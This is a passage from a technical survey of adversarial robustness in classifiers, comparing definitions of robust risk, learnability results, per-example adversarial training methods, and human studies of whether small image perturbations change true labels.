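Kernel classifiers, which weight every training input by its distance, are neighbourhood consistent if the weights fall off faster than any polynomial and the distance scale of that decay shrinks slowly as the training set grows. In regions without data, the closest training inputs then outweigh all the others. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared two kernels on synthetic data with 20% label noise, using three trials of 20 test points. With exponential weights, the share of points classified correctly throughout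 the region approached the maximum of 80% for κ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With polynomial weights, ordinary accuracy was good, but these shares did not converge.

### The margin rate

Chowdhury and Urner also offer a rule for choosing a single radius r. The rule is to keep the margin rate Φ(r), the share of inputs within r of the boundary of the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, at or below some δ. Their bound for distributions that nearly meet the margin condition then guarantees that the adversarial risk of the most accurate classifier and the standard risk of the most robust classifier are each within δ of the lowest possible.

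For the two balanced normal classes centred on −1 and +1, Φ(0.5) is 24%, and keeping Φ below 1% requires a radius of at most about 0.02. That is much smaller than the distance of 1 between an input at −1 and the boundary. In the four-point example, Φ is 0 up to a radius of 0.1, 1/2 from there to 0.55, and 1 beyond that.

Classifiers with close risks can still differ widely, as the two noisy rectangles showed at r = 0.1. Chowdhury and Urner state that the classifiers in that example disagree on half of all inputs whenever Φ(r) is at most 10%, which means every r up to 0.1, but the example shows this only for radii just under 0.1. Following the label switch lowers standard risk by 5 points but adds 0.55r of risk under attack, so the Bayes classifier is still the better of the two when r is below about 0.091.

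When labels are certain, the disagreement is at most a share δ, but Chowdhury and Urner observe that this guarantee can fail as soon as the radius exceeds the limit. In the two-point example, the limit is half the distance between the inputs, although accuracy has to fall only when the radius exceeds the full distance.

### The adaptive robust loss

Chowdhury and Urner therefore replace the fixed radius. Let B_h(x) be the largest ball around x on which a classifier h gives one label, and let h_B be the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier. The adaptive robust loss of h at (x, y) is 1 if h(x) ≠ y or if B_h(x) does not contain B_{h_B}(x), and 0 otherwise. When h = h_B the two balls are the same, so the adaptive risk of h_B equals its standard risk. Since no classifier's adaptive risk can be lower than its standard risk, h_B minimises both. The definition alone therefore rules out a trade-off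 for every distribution, as it does with a Bayes reference labeller.

Computing the loss requires h_B, which nobody knows for real data, so they also define a version for a labelled dataset. For each data point, let ρ be the distance to the nearest data point with a different label. The classifier must give the correct label throughout the ball of radius cρ around the point, where c is a constant of at most 1/2. Balls around points with different labels then cannot overlap, because if the points are d apart, each has a ρ of at most d, so their radii add up to at most d.

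In the four-point example, ρ is 0.2 for both inputs on the left and 1.1 for both on the right. With c = 1/2 the radii are 0.1, 0.1, 0.55 and 0.55, and three simple classifiers score as follows:

| Classifier | Standard risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk, ε = 0.1 | Constant-in-the-ball risk, ε = 0.5 | Empirical adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above height 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Label of the nearest input | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
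| 1 above height 1.45 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The small radius does not distinguish the first two rows, and the large one favours a classifier that mislabels an input. Only the adaptive loss identifies the classifier that is accurate and keeps its boundaries away from the inputs on both sides. At c = 1/2 this loss is strict, since moving the right-hand boundary from 1.45 to 1.4 causes an error at (1, 0.9). With c = 0.4, that boundary can lie anywhere from 1.34 to 1.56.

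The empirical version is vulnerable to label noise. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the nearest differently labelled neighbour of an input deep inside its class is, on average, about its fifth nearest neighbour. As the dataset grows, these neighbours get closer, so ρ shrinks to 0 even far from any real boundary. A k-nearest-neighbour vote with a large enough k averages out the noise, but ρ depends on the distance to a single opposite label.

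Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, use the same ε for every data point but cut each ball off where another data point becomes closer. The resulting regions never overlap, however large ε becomes, so a classifier that gives every point the label of its nearest data point is correct on all of them. Once ε is very large, it is the only such classifier, except for how it labels points equally close to two data points. This result covers only the training data, and the 2017 analysis shows how badly the same classifier does on new inputs when the labels are random.

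Chowdhury and Urner also use the balls for training. They add random points from each ball to the data, with the label of the ball's centre. They proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on this data with c = 1/2 still approaches perfect accuracy if labels are certain, but the number of samples in their bound grows exponentially with the dimension. They also trained small networks on five synthetic shapes with c = 2/3. On one shape, a pair of sine curves, the network's ordinary error was 10.4% without added points, 7.1% with the best fixed radius and 3.8% with adaptive radii.

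The adaptive method had the lowest or tied-lowest ordinary error on each of six small real datasets, but the lowest adaptive loss on only two. The evidence therefore supports adaptive radii more as a way to avoid losing accuracy than as a way to gain robustness.

### Training with a different radius for each image

Researchers who train image classifiers also vary the radius or the target label by example, but they usually base the choice on the network's current behaviour rather than distances between classes. Some methods give extra weight to images near the network's decision boundary, while others reduce the perturbation there. In the second group, *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* reported in 2022 that adversarial training widens margins in some directions more than necessary, and countered this by adding deliberately mislabelled helper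 examples.

*Robust Alignment* directly tested the effect of images near the boundary, which it defines as correctly classified training images that an attack of radius 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius, can make the network misclassify. Reducing the perturbation of these images to 0.8/255 or to zero left the network's robustness almost unchanged, and a suitable small perturbation improved its accuracy. Reducing the perturbation of the other correctly classified images made the network much less robust.

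The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack at the usual radius of 8/255. MMA (2020) adapts each image's radius to its estimated margin, and ReBAT (2023) trains with a uniform radius. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) supplies the figures for ReBAT with a larger radius.

| Training method | Radius in training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
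|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | set by each image's margin | 85.5% | 37.2% |
| ReBAT | 8/255 for all | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| ReBAT, larger radius | 10/255 for all, late in training | 77.6% | 50.9% |
| *Robust Alignment*, built on ReBAT | 0.8/255 near the boundary, 8/255 for other correctly classified images | 82.8% | 51.7% |

Enlarging the radius for every image lowers accuracy by 4.5 points and raises robustness by 0.2 points. The method in the last row improves on ReBAT in both columns, but it also adds a term that encourages consistent predictions on blends of perturbed images, so the smaller radius accounts for only part of the improvement. MMA is the most accurate of the four, but its accuracy under attack is more than 13 points lower than ReBAT's.

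Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, vary both the radius and the target label. Their method uses a single-step attack, which takes little compute. It ranks the 128 images in each training batch by the network's confidence in the correct label and sets radii from 4/255 for the least confident to 12/255 for the most confident. With their settings, only about eight images at each end get a radius other than 8/255. For images the network misclassifies, the method also raises the target for the correct label and lowers it for the wrong label the network rates most likely.

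In a preliminary test, they split each batch into 32 groups by confidence and halved the radius for only the least confident group. Standard accuracy rose by 1.06 points, and accuracy under two common attacks rose by 0.47 and 0.41 points. Raising the radius for low-confidence images could make training collapse, leaving a network that resists only the attack it was trained on.

The full method reached 60.4% accuracy under PGD, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps, compared with 56.4% for TDAT, the earlier method on which it builds. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, the two were nearly equal at 48.08% and 48.06%, with standard accuracies of 82.7% and 82.5%. The four-point gain under PGD therefore mostly reflects images on which PGD fails and AutoAttack succeeds. These figures come from each method's best checkpoint. At the end of training, the new method led by 0.8 points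 under AutoAttack.

Randomized smoothing can also adapt to the data. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and guarantees that the majority answer stays the same within a certain radius. More noise permits a larger radius but hides detail in the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a second model to pick the noise level for each input. The target for each training input is the level that gave the largest guaranteed radius. The second model needs its own guarantee, since an adversary could otherwise alter the input to change the noise level.

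### An attacker's budget does not shrink

An attacker who can change every pixel by 8/255 can do so to any image, including one close to another class, so a definition that shrinks the ball there leaves out some of these attacks. For the two balanced normal classes, the Bayes classifier's adaptive risk is 15.9%, but an attacker with ε = 0.5 makes it err 30.9% of the time. Anyone who wants to predict the error rate under attack needs the second figure. Kim and colleagues raise the related worry that if a model is robust only within a small uniform radius, attackers can use a larger budget.

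The reply is that no constant answer is correct close to a boundary. In the four-point example, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can move the input (−1, 0.9) to (−1, 1.1), which is a genuine input with label 1. A classifier that still answers 0 there gets the genuine input wrong when nobody is attacking. Kim and colleagues make the same objection to large radii, under which real data points of one class become adversarial examples for another.

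This reply is sound, but some classifiers still do better than others against a fixed budget. At ε = 0.5, the nearest-input classifier fails on both left-hand inputs under attack, whereas the classifier with its boundary at height 1.45 fails on only one of them, with or without an attack. The nearest-input classifier has the lower adaptive loss, but it is worse when more than half of the inputs are under attack.

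The reply has a further limit for image classifiers. Among the CIFAR-10 cats and dogs that Pydi and Jog examined, no two images of opposite classes lay within 80/255 of each other under the ℓ∞ norm. Chowdhury and Urner's radius, half the distance to the nearest opposite label, would therefore be at least 40/255, or five times the usual 8/255, for every one of those images. An image that is hard for a network to classify can still be far from every image of another class, in which case one label is correct throughout its ball. The case for shrinking its radius in training rests on the measured results, which have to come from attacks with the full budget.

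## What each definition requires for measurement and learning

Benchmarks report accuracy under attack, which is one minus an estimate of constant-in-the-ball risk. One practical reason is that this estimate needs only the classifier and a labelled test set. Measuring error-region or reference-labeller risk also requires labels for the altered inputs, which test sets don't contain. Training data lacks these labels too, which limits what a learner can work out from it.

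### Measuring each risk on a test set

A test example's loss is 1 if some altered input x′ in its ball counts as an error, and 0 otherwise. To check x′ for constant-in-the-ball risk, we run the classifier on it and compare the output with the original example's label y. For error-region risk, we compare the output with the true label of x′ itself, so every x′ needs its own label.

If the inputs are strings of 100 bits and the adversary may flip up to four, each ball contains about 4.1 million strings. A computer can run a small classifier on all of them, but the error-region loss also requires the true label of each string. At one label per second, labeling the ball around a single test example would take 47 days.

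| Quantity | Needed at x | Needed at each x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change risk | prediction | prediction |
| Constant-in-the-ball risk | label | prediction |
| Empirical adaptive loss | label, distance to the nearest data point with another label | prediction |
| Error-region risk | nothing further | prediction, true label |
| Reference-labeller risk | prediction, reference label | prediction, reference label |

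A single altered input that people agree the classifier mislabels is enough to show that the error-region loss is 1. Showing that it is 0 requires knowing the true label throughout the ball. To show that the constant-in-the-ball loss is 0, it is enough to prove that the classifier predicts y throughout the ball. Methods such as randomized smoothing provide such guarantees for some inputs without new labels.

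Even constant-in-the-ball risk is hard to compute exactly for images, because nobody can check every image in a ball. Gourdeau and colleagues note that it is unclear in general how to evaluate either loss on real-valued inputs, although assumptions such as a large margin can help. An attack that misses some errors gives too low an estimate of the risk. A stronger attack can correct the estimate using the same labelled images, so a leaderboard can retest old models whenever someone develops one.

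### Learning under constant-in-the-ball risk

Learning theorists fix a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and ask how many training examples a learner needs to do nearly as well as the best classifier in the class. In the standard version, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner must succeed with high probability for every data distribution.

Whether a class of classifiers is learnable depends on its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Classifiers that output 1 above some threshold on a line can shatter one point but not two, because no threshold gives 1 to the lower point and 0 to the higher, so their VC dimension is 1. Linear classifiers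 in the plane can shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Without an adversary, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the learner can choose the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is also sufficient for learning under constant-in-the-ball risk, whatever perturbations the adversary may use. But choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors under attack, an idealised form of adversarial training, can fail.

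Their counterexample for training sets of size m uses 3m inputs with label 1, surrounded by balls that do not overlap. Each classifier in the class outputs 1 everywhere except at m isolated points, which lie in the balls around m different inputs. No two classifiers share an exception. The class has VC dimension at most 1, because two exceptions of the same classifier always get equal labels, and no classifier outputs 0 at exceptions of two different classifiers.

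The data are spread evenly over 2m of the inputs. Some classifier in the class has all its exceptions around the other m inputs, so its adversarial risk is 0. The learner sees at most m of the 2m inputs. Every classifier in the class is vulnerable at m inputs, so the learner does best to pick one whose vulnerable inputs are all unseen. At least half of the unseen inputs belong to the data, but the learner can't tell which. On average, at least m/2 of the 2m inputs are therefore vulnerable, and the expected risk is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every m into one class, still of VC dimension 1, that no amount of data makes learnable by picking a classifier from the class.

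A classifier from outside the class solves the problem. No two classifiers in the original construction share an exception, so the majority vote of any three outputs 1 everywhere. A learner that may output such a function is called improper. The general learner of Montasser and colleagues also takes a vote, among classifiers trained on small subsets of the data. It treats every point in a training input's ball as another example with the same label, which constant-in-the-ball risk permits.

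### Two improvements from 2026

The 2019 bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with the VC dimension V. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently reduced it to order V/γ for an adversarial risk of at most γ, if some classifier in the class has an adversarial risk of 0. If none does, Hanneke and Shaeiri need order V/γ² examples to come within γ of the lowest adversarial risk in the class. Both rates match those of ordinary learning, so in the worst case over distributions, an adversary increases the amount of data needed by at most a constant factor.

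Hanneke and Shaeiri train one classifier on every subset of the training examples and take a majority vote. Each classifier has the fewest possible errors under attack on its own subset. If some classifier in the class has no errors under attack, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the vote fails under attack on q of the training examples when each is left out in turn. For each of these, fix a point in its ball where the vote errs.
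2. At least half of the subsets without that example produce a classifier that errs at the fixed point. These are at least a quarter of all subsets.
3. The average classifier therefore errs at a quarter or more of the q points, and at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that errs at q/5 or more.
4. A classifier trained on an example is right throughout its ball. A subset whose classifier errs at q/5 given points must therefore omit all the corresponding examples, and only a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do.
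5. The VC dimension limits the number of different error patterns on the q points to about (2.72q/V)^V. For q ≥ 60V, there are too few patterns to account for one subset in 16.

So q is less than 60V, however large the training set is. With V = 10 and 100,000 examples, the expected adversarial risk is at most about 0.6%.

Computation can still grow exponentially with the VC dimension, V. Montasser's method needs a number of training runs proportional to the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. It can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, or 2,047 for V = 10, although for linear classifiers it is close to V. For some classes, any learner that relies on such training runs and makes fewer than the dual VC dimension has a risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. In ordinary learning, a vote among three trained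 classifiers is enough.

These guarantees concern the worst-case distribution. On a particular distribution, robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a family of problems with normally distributed classes in which a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows at least roughly as the square root of the dimension. Any trade-off in the definition also applies to the learner, such as the one that arises when two inputs with opposite labels are less than ε apart.

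### Two functions that no data can tell apart

Error-region risk has no trade-off over the set of all classifiers, but the learner still has to find the target, which can be impossible. Gourdeau and colleagues show why, using the earlier example of strings whose first two bits are always equal and two "dictators", functions that return a single bit. Let c₁ return the first bit and c₂ the second, and let the adversary flip one bit.

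1. Toss a fair coin to choose c₁ or c₂ as the target, and draw any number of training strings.
2. Both functions give every training string the same label. The data therefore carry no information about the coin, and the learner's output h does not depend on it.
3. Draw a test string, say one that begins with 00. The adversary can change it to begin with 10, where c₁ gives 1 and c₂ gives 0.
4. Whatever h answers there, it disagrees with c₁ or c₂. The loss of h measured against c₁ and its loss measured against c₂ add up to at least 1, and the same argument works for strings that begin with 11.
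5. Averaging over test strings gives ER₁(h, c₁) + ER₁(h, c₂) ≥ 1, where the second function in each bracket is the target. The expected risk over the coin toss is therefore at least 1/2, and for at least one of the two targets the learner's expected risk is 1/2 or more.

A learner that compromises between the two targets can do worse than one that guesses. If h = c₁, its risk is 0 or 1, depending on the coin. If h answers 1 only when both bits are 1, its risk is 1 for either target, because with one flip the adversary can always reach a string where only the target's bit is 1. On that string the target gives 1 and h gives 0.

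The two definitions differ more if we change the data so that the first three bits are always equal. Flipping one bit never changes the majority of the three, so the majority classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0, and a learner can find it from the data. But if the target returns the first bit, the majority classifier has an error-region risk of 1. No sample distinguishes this target from the functions that return the second or third bit.

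The problem also affects reference-labeller risk when the two bits are equal, the first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reference is one of the two dictators, c₁ or c₂. If a classifier has a standard risk of 0, its reference-labeller risks relative to c₁ and c₂ add up to at least 1. A definition can therefore guarantee that an accurate and robust classifier exists even when a learner cannot identify it from data. Here a learner can easily reach perfect standard accuracy, but it can only guess which perfectly accurate classifier is also robust.

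### Only trivial classes are learnable for every distribution

The problem affects almost every class, not just dictators. Gourdeau and colleagues call a class trivial if it contains at most two functions and these differ on every string, so that one labelled example identifies the target. They proved that no other class can be learned under error-region risk for every distribution from a number of examples polynomial in n, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

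In any other class, some two functions agree on one string and disagree on another. Flipping bits one at a time to turn the first string into the second must at some point lead from a string z where the functions agree to a neighbour where they disagree. The proof uses a distribution in which every string has some probability, but nearly all strings drawn match z on the bits the two functions use. If the functions use 100 bits and each bit differs from z's with probability one in a billion, a million training strings all match z on those bits with probability about 90%. The learner then cannot tell the two functions apart, but the adversary can make them disagree on nearly every test string. Gourdeau notes that even unlimited data do not help if z is the only string that ever occurs.

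The learner of Montasser and colleagues cannot avoid this, because it creates extra training examples by giving every point in the ball around an input that input's label. Under error-region risk, some of those labels may be wrong.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

One remedy is to exclude such distributions. Gourdeau and colleagues consider distributions in which strings that differ in one bit have probabilities within a constant factor of each other. The uniform distribution satisfies this condition. The two-dictator example violates it because strings beginning with 00 occur and strings beginning with 10 do not.

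For these distributions, FIND-S, the algorithm that Diochnos and colleagues tested, can learn conjunctions without negated bits if the adversary can flip at most order log n bits. FIND-S recovers short targets exactly. Under the uniform distribution, about 15,600 examples are enough to identify a 10-bit target among 100 bits with 95% probability. When the target is long, the adversary can rarely set all of the target's bits to 1, so the target and the hypothesis are both almost always 0 throughout the ball.

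The limit on flips is essential. Suppose the adversary can flip 20 bits, and the target is chosen with equal probability from two conjunctions of 40 bits each, with no bits in common. After a million uniformly random examples, the learner has almost certainly seen only the label 0, so it can't tell which conjunction is the target. In more than half of all strings, at least 20 of the 40 bits in the second conjunction are already 1, so the adversary can make it true while the first stays false. The learner's expected risk is therefore at least about 1/4. Gourdeau proves that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 2^ε. Gourdeau also extends the positive result for order log n flips to decision lists whose rules each test at most a fixed number of bits.

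### Queries for labels and counterexamples

A learner that can ask for the label of any string can exactly learn a conjunction that has no negated bits. It starts with the string of all 1s, sets one bit at a time to 0, and keeps the bits that change the label as the conjunction. For real data, such queries may have no sensible answer. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier handwriting experiment in which the characters generated by a learning algorithm often looked meaningless to the people asked to label them.

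They therefore studied queries about points near the training examples. Queries that return only labels do not help enough. For conjunctions that may include negated bits, under the uniform distribution, a learner with 2^ε examples and 2^(ε−1) label queries still has an expected risk of at least 15/256, or about 6%, for a randomly chosen target. At ε = 20, that is about a million examples and half a million queries. Nearly every answer is 0, and each 0 rules out very few possible conjunctions.

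A counterexample query is more powerful. The learner submits a hypothesis and a training input, and an oracle either confirms that the hypothesis matches the target throughout a ball around that input or returns a point in the ball where they differ. If the oracle's ball is smaller than the adversary's, no number of queries is enough in general. Suppose every input is the all-zero string, and the target is the conjunction of either the first ε bits or the first ε + 1 bits. Both conjunctions are 0 on every string within ε − 1 flips of the input, but they differ when the adversary sets the first ε bits to 1.

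If the two balls are equal, conjunctions become learnable for every distribution. The learner starts with a hypothesis that requires every bit and its negation, so the hypothesis labels every string 0. Each counterexample is a string that the target labels 1 and the hypothesis labels 0, so the learner can remove at least one requirement. For 100 bits, about 11,300 examples and 11,500 queries are enough to reach a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the value of ε.

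For some classes, the queries can go on forever. With thresholds on a line, the oracle can keep returning points closer and closer to the true boundary, and the error-region risk may stay high until the learner's threshold exactly matches the true one, as with the threshold at 0.001 in the earlier example. Gourdeau and colleagues solve this by limiting the adversary's precision. The adversary may use a point only if the hypothesis and the target each assign a single label to all points within distance τ of it, and the two labels differ. For thresholds between 0 and 1 with τ = 1/1024, a learner then needs at most nine counterexamples for each training input.

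Adversarial training also gives the learner counterexamples, but each keeps the label of the original input. Under error-region risk, identifying a true counterexample requires someone who knows the correct label of the altered input, which the test set lacked.

### When the data are enough but the computation is not

Computation can be an obstacle as well as the amount of data. Gourdeau and colleagues start from any learning problem that no fast algorithm can solve, write each input bit 2ε + 1 times, and append the correct label as a final bit. A classifier that reads the final bit is perfectly accurate, but the adversary can flip that bit. A robust classifier takes the majority in each block of copies and applies the original target function. It has a standard risk of 0, and because at most ε flips cannot change any majority, it is also perfectly robust under both constant-in-the-ball and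 error-region risk.

A moderate number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier, but a fast algorithm for finding one would also solve the original problem. One could encode the original training examples in the new form, run the algorithm, and apply the resulting classifier to a new input encoded with a random final bit. A learner with limited computing time can find an accurate classifier but not a robust one, although this is not a trade-off in the strict sense.

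## How often small perturbations change the true label in image data

For an accurate classifier, the definitions give nearly the same risk if small perturbations almost never change the true label. People decide the true label of digits and photographs, so researchers can test this by showing altered images to viewers. The result depends heavily on the perturbation radius. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and both radii became standard tests in later work. The MNIST radius is large enough for an attacker to turn a black background pixel clearly grey, while the CIFAR-10 radius is about a tenth as large.

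### Digits that people read differently

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images that an attack had changed to fool a network, and a third saw images with changes of about the same size meant to fool people as well. For MNIST, a team member made the third set by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. The table shows how often participants chose the original image's correct label.

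| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Changed to fool the network | Changed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

On MNIST, changes of the same size either left people's answers the same or changed nearly all of them. An experiment that uses only attacks on networks can therefore miss most of the label changes that are possible within a radius. The CIFAR-10 rows are less informative about current benchmarks, because their distances are 12 and 3 times the usual radii. Participants also became much less confident about the CIFAR-10 images in the last column, so many of these images had probably become unclear without turning into another object. Participants remained confident about the hand-edited digits.

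Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, automated the search for label changes on MNIST, and Tramèr and colleagues extended the experiment. The algorithm finds the training digit of another class that is closest to a given test digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then moves the test digit towards it as far as the perturbation limit permits. Tramèr and colleagues also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and a new label again required 70% agreement.

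| Alteration | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The gap between 37% and 88% at the same radius shows how much the measured share depends on the quality of the search. Each figure is a lower bound on the share of digits that have an image with a different true label within that radius.

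Networks trained for robustness mostly kept the old label on digits whose true label had changed. When the change was made at radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with human viewers 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and the drop was already visible in networks trained at radii below 0.1.

Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to black or white, so a change of 0.4 seldom moves one across the threshold, and the classifier is very robust to changes of that size. But a person sees a stroke with a brightness of 0.4 as part of the digit, so adding one can change the true label. The classifier misses the change because it turns the stroke black before classifying the image.

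Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test digits, it provably gives the original label to every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. On the algorithm's 100 examples at that distance, its predictions matched the original label 96% of the time but the viewers' labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the viewers 12% of the time. The guarantee is correct for constant-in-the-ball risk, but the network's error-region loss is 1 on the other 88% of those digits.

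A geometric example by Jacobsen and colleagues shows that one flaw can expose a classifier to both attacks that change the true label and attacks that preserve it. Inputs have 500 coordinates and lie on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify the sphere. It measures an input's length but ignores ten of the coordinates, which hardly affects its accuracy on unaltered inputs. An adversary can move an input from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding a perturbation of length about 0.7 in the ignored coordinates, and the classifier will still measure a length of about 0.99 and answer "inner". The adversary can also move an input along the outer sphere, shifting part of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier wrongly answers "inner".

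### Attacked photographs at the benchmark radius

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the most informative count for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The team trained a network that reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and misclassified the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images and rated their confidence. The team members later labelled the unaltered versions too.

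The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This gave 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones, which make up 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, or 2.8% of the test set, most of the people made the same wrong prediction as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed another animal or object. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

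On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they would have been right on all the other images, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The attack targeted the network, and the digit experiments suggest that an attack on people would do more damage, so this figure should not be read as a human limit. The attack also did not cause all the human errors. The viewers' accuracy on the unaltered versions was about 25 percentage points higher, but they still misread roughly one in ten. Over the whole test set, the attack lowered their accuracy by about 6.6 points. The sample was also small and unusual, since all three were researchers who knew the purpose of the study.

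Bartoldson and colleagues compared this result with a prediction for neural networks. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data, fitted a curve to the results, and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect data. They took the match with the human figure as a sign that invalid images set the limit. The match is suggestive, but the two figures measure different things, because the attacks were designed to fool each network and not the human viewers.

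Later work on the same radius is less systematic. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack at 8/255 that made a model classify a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, gave the same answers as the model. These two selected images show that such changes exist but not how common they are. Fort also found that an earlier attack on the same defence had exceeded the limit by up to 20 times, because each round started from the previous round's output. Claims that the label changes at a given radius therefore require checking the actual distance from the original image.

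*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed a much larger group, 330 people, but asked them whether an image looked perturbed. This question doesn't measure whether the true label changed, because people can notice speckle on a photograph of a horse and still see a horse.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the opposite premise, that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people, and look for the cause in the networks. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images it assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small step is enough to enter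 it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. The 727 invalid images show that the premise is too strong, but the 1,902 valid images, 72% of the errors that Bartoldson and colleagues examined, still need an explanation of this kind.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with four ImageNet networks trained at ℓ∞ radius 4/255. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty participants chose between the two labels, giving ten judgements per picture. Each network agreed with the participants 49–51% of the time on the pictures designed around it, whereas a participant's choice matched the majority of the others about 86% of the time.

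The average of 50% follows from the design, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with whichever label a person chooses. The more informative result is that no network did much better than the others. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time, so the robust networks' boundaries are often in the wrong place by human standards. However, the experiment doesn't measure how often a label changes within 4/255, because the pictures were new images and not small perturbations of photographs.

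### A bound on certified accuracy from label uncertainty

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* tries to calculate the effect of uncertain labels without asking viewers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof guarantees the correct label throughout the ball. The method estimates the highest value that any classifier could reach:

1. Place a smooth bump on each training image and add up the bumps of each class. This technique, kernel density estimation, gives an estimate of where the images of that class occur.
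2. Spread the probability at each point evenly over the ball around it, because robustness requires the whole ball to have the label of its centre.
3. Give each point the class that is now most probable there, and mark every point whose ball contains more than one class.
4. Count all the spread-out probability at marked points as error. Elsewhere, count the probability of the less likely classes.

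For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the estimated upper limit on certified accuracy is 67.49%. The best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so later methods could gain less than five percentage points if the estimate is right.

There is good reason to doubt the limit, which is meant to apply to every classifier. Bunzel lists a CIFAR-10 network with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its accuracy at 2/255 cannot be lower, since every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. AutoAttack can miss errors, but it would have to miss them on nearly 8% of the test images for the limit to hold.

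The formula itself can also overstate the error, because it in effect applies the adversary's radius twice. For example, if two equally common inputs with opposite labels lie 2.5ε apart on a line, their ε-balls don't overlap, so the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk is 0. Step 2 spreads each input over an interval of width 2ε, and step 3 then marks every point within ε of both intervals. A quarter of the spread-out probability lies at marked points, so the formula gives an error of 25%.

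The density estimate adds further uncertainty. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, which leaves much empty space between training images, and the width of the bumps determines how much the classes overlap there. Pydi and Jog's lower bound for noisy images similarly depended on the chosen noise level. The 2024 study also estimated the ordinary Bayes error with a different method, which gave only 3–5% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. It attributed the much larger error in its robust bound to the robustness requirement, but some of the difference may come from the change of method.

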